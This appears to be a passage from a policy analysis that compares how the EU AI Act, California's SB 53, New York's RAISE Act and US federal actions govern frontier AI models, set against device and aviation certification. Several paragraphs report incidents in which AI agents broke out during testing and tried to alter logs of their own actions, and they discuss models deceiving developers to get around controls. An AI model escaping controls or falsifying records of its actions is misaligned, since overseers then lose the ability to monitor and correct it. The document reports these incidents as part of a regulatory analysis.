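The AI Act's requirements for the detector do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities they needed. The requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and education will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The detector still needs a certificate under device law, but nobody has to check it against the AI Act yet.

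MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, says that medical technologies will remain under both laws. By contrast, the Omnibus moved industrial machinery to the group of products governed mainly by their own sector's law, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Aircraft were already in that group, so the Act's requirements reach them through aviation rules such as EASA's NPA 2025-07.

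If a type of device is on sale before August 2028, its maker can keep selling new copies without meeting the AI requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that launched the detector in July 2028 could therefore have a reason not to retrain it for years. The FDA created change plans to remove that incentive.

### The route for a frontier model

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights from theft.

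In July 2025, independent experts chosen by the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter closely follows the labs' own practice. Each developer writes a framework that covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer defines levels for each risk and decides which levels it will accept. It then compares its model with these levels and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

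The developer presents its evidence in a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the day of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the public may be using the model before any official has read it.

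Under the Code, qualified outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The developer can also skip it if an early search for qualified evaluators, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds none. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

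Few organisations can test frontier models, so developers might use the second exception often. A lab that cannot find an evaluator may go ahead without one. Certification authorities are also short of experts, but their applicants have to wait, and PilotEye has waited nearly five years.

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers of frontier models are not on the list. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls Meta the most prominent company not to sign.

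Companies that do not sign the code of practice must still obey the Act and show by other means that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity.

### What the AI Office can do

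The AI Office's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

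Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models even before release. But the Commission must first decide that an evaluation is needed, and a lab does not have to wait for one before releasing its model.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman told journalists in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall so far.

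The break-ins during tests raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes before release, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it could argue that the exemption applies. That argument would be weaker for a model that a lab was already selling.

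The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents anyway. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting, says that officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says that by late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there were and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

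Uuk also describes an open letter in which researchers and civil society groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Currently, the Office would mostly have to compare one company document with another.

The Omnibus gives the Office stronger powers over products that a lab builds on its own model, such as chatbots. Officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. However, OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in the United States, where European inspectors cannot enter premises on their own authority.

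These powers do not extend to medical devices. If a company built a symptom checker on a frontier model, a notified body would assess the device while the AI Office supervised the underlying model. The Act requires a written agreement under which the lab gives the device maker the information and technical access it needs to comply. The agreement could give the maker some warning when the lab retrains the model, though a small company would have little bargaining power.

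### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53, the first US law written specifically for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025). Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, these companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce risks, but the law sets no fixed tests.

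New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as close to California's law in many respects.

The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), leaves the developer to choose its own capability thresholds and decide what counts as adequate protection. The developer's framework must explain how it sets those thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any important change with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk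 assessments.

Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's Code has its own categories and deadlines:

| Rules | Deadline for an incident report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |
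| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million for each later one |

Brookings, a research institute, reports California's deadlines, and the law firm ZwillGen reports its penalty. California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

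The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. New York's definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control, if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

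The Hugging Face attack might not qualify under these definitions. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The last category is the most likely to apply, because the agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions and the test was not designed to provoke deception. But OpenAI would first have had to conclude that the attempt showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The June breach of Australia's Medicare portal is even less likely to count. The definitions leave out most near misses, which aviation authorities learn a great deal from.

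The state laws cover models before release in one respect, by requiring large developers to give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. In New York these are due every three months unless the company and the state agree on another schedule. California also protects employees who report serious dangers, although legislators removed contractors from this protection, according to the Assembly's analysis.

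From 2027, a large developer may not develop or run a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the office does not judge whether the model is safe. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

In both states the attorney general can sue for penalties, but no official can block a model's release. These limited laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

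### How OpenAI adapted its policy to the law

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. The framework covers the same four risks as the Code, which are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is not one of the three abilities that OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework, so the European rules probably led OpenAI to include it.

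OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers its legal duties. California's attorney general could penalise a company for breaking its published framework, but OpenAI could argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework counts for that purpose. The state might then be unable to enforce the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development of a Critical model, which OpenAI arguably kept only in part.

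A lab that can choose its own legal duties also has a reason to promise less. If a lab sets a strict limit and fails to meet it, the state can fine the lab, whereas a competitor that only promised to "consider" the risk has broken no commitment. Device makers are less free to set weak limits, because the FDA can reject a change plan whose limits are too loose.

### The federal withdrawal of two models

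In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that the government was in practice licensing models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the access framework.

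The Commerce Department kept a product off the market against its maker's wishes, as a certification authority can, but did so without a published safety standard for frontier models. An aircraft maker knows years in advance which failure rates the FAA allows and which kinds of evidence it normally accepts. If the FAA refuses a design, the maker can find out which requirement it missed, fix the problem and apply again.

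Without such a standard, Anthropic could not have shown in advance that its models were acceptable. Their return on 1 July did not establish that they were safe either, since nobody had certified them against any standard. A lab with no standard to meet has good reason to build good relations with officials, which may do more to get its models released than better evidence would.

A power to block does have one important advantage, because a government can use it before anyone has agreed on a standard. California's DMV also acted quickly against Cruise, but it was enforcing published rules, and Cruise knew which permits it needed.

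| Route | Who sets the standard | Who checks | When | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device with a learned component, EU | EU law, with details from standards bodies | A notified body | Before sale | The notified body |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk, EU | The developer, within the duties in the Act | The developer and evaluators it appoints, then the AI Office if it chooses | Mainly around release | Nobody in advance, though the Commission can seek withdrawal |
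| Frontier model, California and New York | The developer, on topics listed in the law | The developer, which reports to the state | At release and after incidents | Nobody |
| Frontier model, US federal government | No published safety standard | Federal officials, if the lab gives access | Up to 30 days before release | The Commerce Department, if export controls apply |

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government clearer powers by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, which also describes the proposed regulator. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards,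 so its regulator could face the same difficulty the Commerce Department faced in June. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. None had become law by 4 December.

### The case for approval before release

A later recall cannot undo some harms, such as the spread of published model weights or bad advice that people have already followed. Requiring approval before release would also bind every lab that wanted to sell in the same market, which would weaken Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause. An authority that disagreed with a lab's risk assessment could withhold approval, whereas METR publishes its objections.

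The most obvious drawback is delay. EU legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, but its requirements for AI in products will not take effect until 2028. A standard for frontier models that relied on particular tests could be out of date much sooner. Models improved so quickly on the hacking test Cybench that a pass mark set in 2025 would have been of little use to an authority by mid-2026.

An authority could avoid this problem by requiring a safety case instead of a test score, as the UN now does for driverless vehicles. Developers could then change their tests as models improved. But the authority would need staff who can find weaknesses in each safety case, and those people are scarce. Christoph reports that the AI Office's unit for the most capable models is small, and cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

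Poor tests would also lead an authority to block many safe models. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a review catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly stops 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it would block an average of 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, so about 84 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. That could still be worthwhile if a dangerous release might kill thousands of people and a mistaken refusal delayed a safe model by a few weeks. It would be hard to defend if the dangers were small or the delays lasted years. An authority could reduce the delays by giving every model a quick review first, and a long one only to those that fail it.

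Companies can also gain too much influence over the people who check them. European device makers choose and pay their notified body. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The EU later required unannounced visits but still lets manufacturers choose their notified body. A frontier AI authority would probably have to hire from the labs and rely on them for computing power and data, as the FAA relied on Boeing's engineers.

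Large labs might welcome costly approval rules if smaller competitors could not afford to comply. A high revenue threshold like California's protects small companies, but it would exempt a small developer that trained a dangerous model. A threshold based on computing power applies regardless of a developer's size, though it may miss dangerous models trained with less computing power.

An approval rule also has to start early enough to cover testing. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, which requires approval only before release, OpenAI could have run the test that led to the Hugging Face attack without approval. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies might have seen the warning signs in May if OpenAI's staff had told them or given them access to the logs.
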